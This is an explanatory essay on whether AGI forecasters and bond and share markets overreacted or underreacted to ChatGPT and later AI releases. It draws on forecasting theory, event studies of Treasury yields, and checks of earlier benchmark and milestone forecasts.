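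Underreaction is even harder to detect in one person. A forecaster who starts at 20% and lowers it by the same amount every year until 2040 has a total movement of only about 0.002, and that can be the correct response to 18 years without AGI. So no single forecaster can fail the test by moving too little. People who never noticed a piece of evidence also pass, because their forecasts are consistent with what they did notice. A researcher who underreacted to GPT-3 in 2020 by ignoring it, then responded sensibly to ChatGPT, would look rational.

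### Thousands of forecasters, one piece of news

Adding more forecasters doesn't help much if they all follow the same news. If 1,000 people had exactly Dina's beliefs and both releases impressed them, they would all go from 20% to 60%, and a statistician who treated them as independent would wrongly be almost certain that they overreact. If ChatGPT disappointed them, they would all drop to zero, and the same statistician would wrongly be almost certain that they underreact.

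Real forecasters differ more than this, but the problem remains. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If excess movement has a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of forecasters, averaging 1,000 of them gives only as much information as averaging 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.8), or about 1.25, independent forecasters.

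The tournament forecasters were also reacting to the same news, so Augenblick and Rabin treated errors on the same event as related. They could still reach a conclusion because they had 291 events, whereas the chatbot shock is closer to one event, or perhaps two.

This kind of test can need a lot of data, as a study of sports forecasts shows. *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) examines the live win probabilities that ESPN publishes during games, using the highest probability that the losing team reached in each game. If the probabilities are rational and neither team starts above 90%, the loser should reach 90% in about one game in nine, so such a collapse usually doesn't mean the forecast was bad. In 1,832 American football games, the peaks roughly matched the theory. In 8,261 basketball games, peaks that should have occurred at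 most 10% of the time occurred 13% of the time. Even with that many games, the researchers could not tell whether ESPN's model overreacted to baskets or the published figures had some other flaw.

### Why dates are harder to test than probabilities

Most of the famous AI forecasts are dates, and Augenblick and Rabin proved that the movement test doesn't work on a series of expected dates alone. A forecaster's average expected date for AGI might be 2060, with a 99% chance that next year's news will bring it forward to 2050 and a 1% chance that the news will reveal a fundamental obstacle and push it back to 3050. The average is still 2060, so the forecaster is rational, but an outsider will almost certainly see the date move ten years earlier. If the forecaster expects similar news every year, the outsider will probably see this happen repeatedly.

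Probabilities differ from expected dates because they have to stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 20% fixes the uncertainty at 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), but someone who gives an expected date of 2060 could be sure of the decade or have almost no idea.

The missing information is the variance, the average squared distance between the possible dates and the expected one. Once the variance is known, the earlier result holds again, and the expected squared movement of the date equals the expected fall in its variance. A range of possible dates is enough to set a rough limit on this movement. If a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2100 and has an expected date of 2060, the average total squared movement can be at most (2100 − 2060) × (2060 − 2025), or 1,400 squared years. A single jump of 26 years, the size of the Metaculus fall, accounts for 676 of those. This method doesn't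 work for the many forecasters who give some probability to AGI never arriving, because they have no expected date.

That is one reason forecasters publish medians, but a median is no easier to test. A forecaster's current median doesn't have to equal the average of the medians they expect to hold later. Suppose someone gives a 55% chance that AGI will arrive in 2035 and a 45% chance that it will arrive in 2100, so their median is 2035. The next piece of news is equally likely to raise the 55% to 65% or lower it to 45%. If it rises, the median stays at 2035, and if it falls, the median moves to 2100. Their average future median is therefore about 2067 rather than 2035, even though their probabilities are consistent.

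A proper test would need the same people to give probabilities several times for fixed deadlines, such as 2030 and 2040. A full set of probabilities for every possible period would also work, because the equality holds when movement and uncertainty are each summed over all the periods. The forecasts would also have to cover many questions that don't depend on the same news. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement across all the data is at least 3. Dina's revision adds 0.08 of movement, so reaching 3 would take 38 revisions like hers, each in response to separate news.

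Even that might be too few to catch a moderate error. They simulated forecasters who treated every signal as 15% weaker than it was. The test detected this underreaction 13% of the time with ten independent questions, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. Nobody has 100 independent questions about AGI, but a panel of AI experts could answer 100 questions about chips, benchmarks and regulation. The result would describe the panel's forecasting habits and only indirectly its reaction to ChatGPT.

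### How often should a small probability become large?

The martingale property also implies that if a forecaster's probability is p, there should be at most a 1/k chance that it ever rises to k times p.

In *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, Aldous (2013) derives results of this kind by imagining a bet. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 5% chance. If the forecaster's probability reaches 50%, a gambler plans to pay the fair price of $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then.

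- The gambler's average cost is $50 times the chance that the probability reaches 50%.
- The average payout is at most $5, because there is only a 5% chance that AGI arrives by 2040.
- A fair bet has an average profit of zero, so the chance of reaching 50% can be at most 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

By the same reasoning, someone whose estimate is 5% should see at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 10%, and at most a 20% chance that it will ever reach 25%. People who say 5% but privately think the next few models will probably raise their estimate to 20% are contradicting themselves. Carlsmith notes that, by this rule, when he put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, he should have seen at most a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double.

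The rule limits large proportional rises in a probability, but not equally large proportional falls. Someone at 10% can rationally see a 60% chance of dropping to 5% if they also see a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The rule does limit falls from near certainty, because they are large proportional rises in the probability of the opposite outcome. Someone at 95% gives the opposite outcome 5%, and should see at most a 50% chance that it ever reaches 10%.

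If news arrives in tiny steps, the limit becomes exact. Out of 1,000 unrelated claims that a rational forecaster puts at 5%, 100 will at some point reach 50%. Half of those will turn out to be true, and the other 50 will look in hindsight like overreactions. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner show that if a claim starts at probability p and turns out to be false, the chance that it reached x along the way is p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2040, a forecaster like Dina, who started at 20%, had a one-in-six chance of reaching 60% at some point.

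People easily mistake ordinary ups and downs for something unusual. During the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, commentators thought that a remarkable number of candidates had risen and then collapsed. Aldous compared prices on the betting site Intrade with the theory. Five candidates reached 20% at some point and three reached 33%, exactly as many as expected. Somewhat more candidates than expected reached lower levels, with ten instead of eight reaching 12.5%.

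We can apply the same limit to the AI revisions described earlier. For the Metaculus row, we assume that users originally gave general AI a 10–20% chance of arriving by October 2031.

| Forecast | Change in probability | Highest chance a rational forecaster could have given such a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 43% |
| AI Impacts survey: high-level machine intelligence by 2047 | About 33% to 50% | About 66% |
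| Metaculus: general AI by October 2031 | 10–20% to 50% | 20–40% |

These are upper limits for the whole life of each question, so a rise within a year or two should be less likely. The last two rows are also group forecasts, which can move when the membership changes. Even so, none of these revisions is so large that a rational person would almost never make it. We are also looking at them because they were large, and among the many things people forecast, each year some small probabilities should triple.

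### When forecasts should drift

A rational forecast can trend predictably, as the politician's chances did in the gaffe example. For AGI, the direction depends on the forecaster's beliefs and on whether they report a date or a probability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a constant 3% chance each year that AGI will arrive. At the start of 2023, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2040 is 1 − 0.97¹⁸, or 42%, and the median date is about 23 years away. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecast changes like this:

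| Start of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Late 2045 | 42% |
| 2024 | Late 2046 | 40% |
| 2030 | Late 2052 | 28% |
| 2035 | Late 2057 | 17% |

Each year without AGI moves the forecaster's median one year later, because the median wait is always 23 years, and lowers the probability of AGI by the fixed deadline. In 2023 the forecaster can be 97% sure that both changes will happen, but can't revise the forecast in advance. The probability is still 42%, the average of a 97% chance that it falls to 40% and a 3% chance that AGI arrives and it rises to 100%.

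So the slow drift toward later dates that commenters noticed on Metaculus in 2021 wasn't necessarily a mistake. The right trend depends on what the forecaster believes. Someone who expects AGI when computing power reaches a certain level, probably around 2045, has no reason to move to 2046 just because a year has passed. But if a forecaster is unsure whether the yearly chance is 1% or 5%, each year without AGI should move their date later by more than a year, because it is also evidence for the lower figure.

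Forecasts can also trend without any deadline effect. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2060 an 80% chance should expect next year's evidence to probably raise that figure. They might see a five-in-six chance of rising to 84% and a one-in-six chance of falling to 60%, which averages 80%. If AGI does arrive by 2060, their forecasts will usually have climbed in small steps, and an observer may wrongly accuse them of updating too slowly.

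For someone below 50%, the same reasoning usually implies small falls and occasional large rises. Carlsmith therefore treats it as a warning sign when sceptics keep becoming more worried, but he describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign halfway along will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%, but there is an 80% chance that the boat will reach the halfway point, find no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to grow more worried in the same way. But the likely rise is only two points, so this doesn't excuse a jump to 50%.

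Over the life of a question, a forecaster who starts at 20% should have a total movement of 0.16 on average, but the steps can be of very different sizes. The forecast will take an average of 1,600 steps to reach 0% or 100% if it moves one point at a time, but only four if it moves 20 points at a time. Thomas Kwa's post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses this kind of calculation to argue that people who follow AI closely should often change their forecasts of catastrophe by a percentage point in a week. A commenter objected that someone who spreads a 50% risk evenly over the next ten years should normally move by only about 0.1 points a week, and then by a huge amount if the catastrophe begins. Which pattern is more rational depends on whether useful evidence arrives steadily or in rare events such as the release of GPT-4.

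A long run of revisions in one direction is still some evidence of sluggish updating, because sluggish forecasters produce such runs more often than rational ones do. But the evidence is weak, and a forecaster's record on many resolved questions would be more informative.

### AGI by Halloween

Gabe M, a commenter on Chris_Leong's post, drew the two straight lines mentioned earlier through Metaculus forecasts for general AI and extended each until the forecast date met the current date. The line through the whole series fell by 5.5 years per year and reached that point in October 2025. The line through forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and reached it on 31 October 2023.

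The second date is easy to reproduce. Metaculus users thought general AI was about ten years away. If the forecast date moves 16 years earlier each year while the calendar moves one year later, the gap shrinks by 17 years per year, so a ten-year gap closes in about seven months.

The idea behind this exercise is sound. Anyone who expected the probability of AGI by 2030 to keep rising on average should have raised their own estimate at once, without waiting for Metaculus to catch up. The Metaculus median also included out-of-date forecasts, which was a reason to expect some of the trend to continue. A forecaster who saw the plot could usefully have asked why the trend should stop there.

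The extrapolation assumes that the news of the next seven months would be as surprising as the previous year's, and in the same direction. But the earlier revisions were responses to particular events, such as new models and jumps in benchmark scores, and extending their trend gives no information about what the laboratories would release next.

For the median to reach Halloween 2023, the probability of AGI by that day had to rise to 50%. Under the limit on rising probabilities, someone who gave it a 2% chance in March should have seen at most a 4% chance of such a rise. If the line were extended a year past Halloween 2023, it would put the arrival of AGI in 2007.

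The result also depended heavily on the choice of line. The line fitted to the whole series put the March 2023 forecast at about 2040, but the actual median was about 2033, so it fit even current forecasts poorly. Another commenter, dsj, pointed out that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. In dsj's reading, Metaculus users made one steep revision in early 2022, and their forecasts had since been roughly flat or falling slowly. If the forecasts were flat, there was no trend to extrapolate to an AGI date.

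Halloween 2023 and October 2025 both passed without the question resolving, so the extrapolation failed. We can't tell from this whether the forecasts in the plot had moved too far.

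## How did bond and share prices react to new AI models?

Long-term US interest rates tended to fall around major AI releases between 2022 and 2025, although in simple economic theory they should rise when people expect AGI sooner. After ChatGPT came out, investors bid up the shares of companies whose staff did work that a chatbot could speed up. We can't tell from either result whether investors reacted by the right amount, and it is hard to infer from the bond result what they believed about AGI.

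### Why AGI should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate on a loan minus inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that it should rise a lot if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or don't expect to be alive to spend the money. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest.

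Economists call the simplest version of this argument the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + (growth in consumption ÷ flexibility)

Impatience is how much people discount the future each year, and it includes the yearly risk of extinction. Flexibility is how readily people move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. With impatience at 1% and flexibility at 1, consumption growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the real interest rate would be 31%.

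Uncertainty works in the other direction. An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor, so people who don't know whether AI will enrich or impoverish them save more in case it impoverishes them. In the version of the rule that allows for this, the rate falls by the variance of growth divided by twice the square of flexibility. Suppose some news about AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3%, but also raises its standard deviation, the typical distance from the expected figure, from 2 to 20 percentage points. With the same impatience and flexibility as before:

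- Before the news: 1% + 2% − 0.02% = 2.98%.
- After the news: 1% + 3% − 2% = 2%.

So the interest rate can fall even when people expect faster growth. It may also fail to rise if people care only about how their spending compares with other people's, or if new products keep extra money just as useful to people as they get richer. But Chow and colleagues found that in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

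Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless.

### What the level of interest rates can rule out

Chow and colleagues pointed out in *AGI and the EMH*, first posted in January 2023, that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Halperin, one of the co-authors, returned to the question in a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The US 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Halperin thought this showed that investors were not confidently expecting 30% annual growth any time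 soon. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%.

Interest rates are also bad at revealing a belief that something is possible but unlikely. Suppose the real rate on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would be 2% without AI. Investors then come to believe that AI may make the payment worthless to them, because they will be dead or too rich to care. To be as willing to buy the bond as before, they would need the following rates:

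| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 7.6% |

The rate Halperin quoted would therefore fit a 20% chance of a radical transformation within 30 years. But nobody knows what the rate would be without AI, and if it were 2.75%, the quoted rate would fit a zero chance equally well. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes interest rates up whatever investors think about AGI.

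### Thirty releases

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying changes in interest rates instead of their level. An event study compares price changes around dated news with price changes at other times. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used this method on US government bonds. Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They tracked bond yields, the yearly returns investors get if they buy at the current price and hold the bond until it matures, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after.

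Long-term bond yields fell after the release of new AI models. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted for about six weeks.

Bond yields respond to many kinds of news, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often a fall like this would happen by chance. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random trading dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year. But release dates may not be random, since one company may hurry out a model in response to another's. In a second test, they therefore kept the real dates and shifted the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days.

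Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values below are corrected for the number of maturities and bond types that Andrews and Farboodi examined.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
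| 17 around which the Metaculus median moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 around which it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is suggestive but not strong. Only one of the four tests gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and correcting for the choice between two window lengths would double that p-value to 0.078.

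The evidence is stronger when the releases are split by whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later. Andrews and Farboodi found that the median date for general AI (on the question with the robotics test) moved earlier in the 15-day windows around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. The correlation between changes in the median and in 20-year Treasury yields was 0.59 over 15 days, but only 0.17 over 30.

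One or two coincidences could distort such a small sample. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the releases that moved Metaculus forecasts to earlier dates, although leaving out some sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. The falls at long maturities also remained unusual when they drew their placebo dates from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports.

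Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not really bad. The Metaculus probability of human-machine parity before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast got too close to 100% to rise much further.

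The link between bond yields and Metaculus forecasts doesn't show that the forecasters were updating correctly. If bond traders and forecasters had both overreacted to a release, yields and median dates would still have moved together.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought the data might show growth expectations rising, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". In a simple model where everyone shares the gains from growth, falling yields have to mean slower expected growth, more uncertainty or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or such abundance that people no longer care about their bonds. The researchers found little sign that uncertainty had changed, which leaves two possibilities:

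- The average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases.
- The average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points over all 30.

Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers look surprisingly large. The second possibility is especially hard to believe. Because a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start in 2022 with a yearly chance of an extreme outcome of at least 2.93%, or almost 60% over 30 years, and then grow steadily less worried, or less hopeful, as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi also rule out a change in this chance as the only explanation, because ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones. An extreme outcome would make both equally worthless, so its probability should not affect their relative price.

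Other explanations don't assume that everyone shares the gains. If AI enriches people who own shares but threatens the wages of people who keep their savings in safe bonds, the second group will save more, and yields will fall even while the economy grows faster. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate drops to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with different assumptions. In that model, a household's wealth when advanced AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and interest rates rise substantially before then.

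Inequality could also lower yields because rich people save a larger share of their income. If AI makes them richer, they will have more money to put into safe assets.

Another possible explanation is that faster growth from AI would raise tax revenue and make the US government less likely to default, so investors would accept a lower return on its bonds. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen around the releases if this were the main explanation.

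Depending on which of these interpretations is right, investors expect either faster or slower growth after a good model release, so we can't convert the falls in yields into a date for AGI.

### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that yields track expectations about AGI. Most of the models Andrews and Farboodi studied are closed, meaning that the developer doesn't release the weights (the numbers produced by training). Björkegren added many open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 24 closed releases and 23 open ones.

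From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13–0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11–0.15 points for open models, although the rise was less statistically certain. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved by similar amounts around releases of open and closed models. If investors had been trading on the date of AGI, yields should have moved in the same direction for both. Perhaps they were thinking about who would profit. A closed model may mainly benefit the company that owns it, while an open one lets many firms build their own AI systems, which they may borrow money to do.

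Björkegren also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus median moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in yields, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two samples are different, and when Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which make open models, their pattern remained but was less statistically significant. There are many ways to divide a few dozen releases, including by performance, nationality and licence, and some will seem to matter by chance.

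### Which shares rose after ChatGPT?

Share prices provide more direct evidence about the effect of ChatGPT's release. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, estimated how useful chatbots might be to each large US company. They had a language model judge whether tools like ChatGPT could make each of 19,265 work tasks much quicker, then used public staff profiles to estimate how much of each company's work consisted of tasks that could be sped up. They sorted the companies into five groups by this estimate.

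From 30 November to 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed group beat those in the least exposed group by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. There was no obvious trend like this before the release, and the gap did not close afterwards. The result was the same when the researchers left out technology companies, so it was not just enthusiasm for firms that might sell AI. The gap shrinks to 0.35% a day after adjusting for five factors that commonly affect share returns, according to the asset manager Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*.

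Investors seem to have been right about the direction. In the following months, the exposed companies' profits grew more than other companies' did, and employers advertised fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations.

But share prices may have moved too slowly. In the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that the gap between the two groups kept widening for several weeks and had passed 9% by 31 March 2023. They thought investors needed time to work out what ChatGPT meant. Share prices drift in a similar way after earnings announcements. However, GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and Schubert showed in a talk, Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), that the gap widened again at that point, so part of the later increase was a response to GPT-4.

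An investor could also have bought these shares without any opinion about AGI, because a company that can answer its customers' emails at half the cost is worth more next year regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. The study also compares companies with each other, so it would miss any change in expectations that raised all share prices equally.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The best-known possible overreaction happened two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia, whose chips many AI companies depend on, lost a record $589 billion in market value. Björkegren mentions press reports that blamed R1, which had made investors question how much companies needed to spend on AI. Nvidia's shares had recovered that loss by the summer.

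A share price can fall and then recover even when investors are being reasonable. For example, a share might be worth $150 if demand for chips stays strong and $100 if it collapses. If investors think there is a 10% chance of a collapse, the share costs $145. If a cheap new model raises that chance to 50%, the price drops to $125. If demand then holds up, the share climbs to $150, and the earlier drop looks like an overreaction in hindsight. Investors faced similar uncertainty in January 2025, because cheaper AI could reduce the demand for chips, or it could increase the use of AI so much that demand rose.

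The delay is harder to explain, because R1 had been public for a week before the crash and US markets had been open on four of those days. If R1 caused the crash, investors were slow to notice it, whether or not they then overreacted.

People also remember the R1 episode because it was so dramatic. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample of 30 releases does not include R1, and Nvidia's shares mostly moved around those releases as they did around the placebo dates. Björkegren found hints that shares in American AI companies did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

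Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of beliefs about AGI. If anything, the arrival of another company that could build a strong model cheaply was a reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Looking for drift or reversal

In Björkegren's data, bond yields moved mostly in the seven trading days before a release and then levelled off. In the weeks after the release, they neither kept drifting, which would suggest underreaction, nor reversed, which would suggest overreaction.

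That is consistent with a correct response, but investors could also have made a mistake that they took longer to fix. The reversals that De Bondt and Thaler found in share prices took three years. A three-year window contains about 24 times as many trading days as a 31-day one, so random movements in yields would be about five times as large, and an effect of 0.1 percentage points would be very hard to detect.

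It is also unclear when investors learned about new models. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. Outside testers had early access to some models, including GPT-4.5 a week before its launch, and a betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move four days before the release. The early fall in yields could be a slow reaction if traders learned about a model two weeks early, or a series of prompt reactions if they learned about it gradually. If nothing leaked, the early fall had nothing to do with the model.

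The windows overlap, too. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell inside about two of the 15-day windows and nearly four of the 30-day ones. For example, xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later, so a late response to Grok 3 would look like an early response to Claude. Andrews and Farboodi separate the responses statistically by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up, which they admit is imperfect. The day of Nvidia's crash also falls within the windows for two models that Google and OpenAI released later that week, so the analysis treats any change in bond yields that day as part of the run-up to those models, even if R1 caused it.

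The repeated falls might be a sign of underreaction, since investors who noticed the pattern should have bought bonds before the next release. Björkegren notes that we would see moves in one direction if AI progress kept surprising people in the same way. But traders often didn't know when the next model was coming, and the average effect disappears when open models are included. Other forces were also stronger over the whole period, since by March 2026 the 30-year real rate was at its highest in more than 20 years.

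The most basic problem is that nobody knows the correct price. To say that investors overreacted to GPT-4, we would need to know how much it revealed about future growth and how much that growth should change yields. Economists don't agree on whether faster growth should raise or lower yields. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also account for only two of the 30 dates, and a bank failure makes the reaction to GPT-4 harder to interpret. Bond prices therefore provide almost no evidence on whether Metaculus users were right to bring their median forward by nine years that winter.

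## Have AI forecasts that can be checked been too slow or too fast?

Most AI forecasts that we can already check were too slow. In 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, superforecasters and AI specialists both badly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks by 2025. After the release, one group of forecasters who expected AGI soon got most 2025 benchmark scores about right, but broader groups again underestimated progress. So there is little sign that ChatGPT made people expect too much of AI over the next year or two. How relevant this is to forecasts of AGI dates depends on how well benchmarks track general ability.

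### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to 31 October 2022, so the forecasts show what informed people expected before they had seen ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for well-argued explanations.

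One question asked when a single AI system would first meet four conditions: pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. These conditions are weaker than those in the Metaculus question on general AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the answers:

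| Group | Number who answered | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI specialists only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

Nine specialists are too few to represent the field. The superforecasters' long-range views were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, a gap that two extra years can hardly explain.

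By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
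|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too slow, the superforecasters much more so. We can use Bayes' rule to see how far these results should shift our trust from the superforecasters to the specialists. The olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the specialists' forecast as on the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65. But better language models caused all four, so the combined ratio is probably closer to that of one typical result, about 3.

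Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On climate technology, the specialists were again more optimistic, but this time they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. People who work on a technology may generally expect more from it, in which case the AI specialists did better partly because their field happened to speed up.

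Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Group medians were much more accurate than individuals but did not beat the trend rule.

### Milestones that researchers misdated

AI researchers' forecasts have not always been too slow. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do the task within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had mastered ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast.

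The researchers predicted a separate date for each task, but their score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 they would have got by giving every task the same 28% chance, or nine in 32. Levermore's method rounded their probabilities down, however, which made their forecasts look somewhat worse than they were.

The 2022 survey's forecasts were much worse. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared both surveys with what had happened by 2023. In the 2016 survey, the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. In the 2022 survey, they placed nine too late and none too early or on time. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

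| Task | When AI did it | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer open-ended questions that are easy to google | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
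| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

The oddest forecast was for writing short, readable Python code for something like sorting a list, given a description and a few examples. In 2022, researchers predicted that AI would take until 2025 to do this, but on Alexander's grading, it already could a year before they made the forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the 2022 forecast as about 2027. The two figures may come from different ways of combining the researchers' answers, but both are too late.

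Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, and so interpreted the questions as describing harder tasks. Alexander checked for this by looking at five milestones that no AI had reached when the survey closed, but that ChatGPT reached about three months later. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, similar to their forecasts for other tasks.

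Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with whatever delay sounds right for a task of that difficulty. A medium-hard task sounds five to ten years away in any year. In 2016 that was roughly true, but by 2022 AI had done many of those tasks or was months from doing them. Over those six years, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same delay, which would have moved it six years. If this is right, researchers' forecasts were already out of date when ChatGPT was released, and part of the 13-year fall in their median date for high-level machine intelligence was a late correction.

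The correction was also incomplete. 80,000 Hours reports that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, conducted seven months after GPT-4 came out, researchers still didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until 2025.

The same survey included a much harder mathematics task, in which an AI system had to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in the survey reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd puts the new median at about 2054, so the date had, if anything, moved later. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026 in which its AI agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid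 flow.

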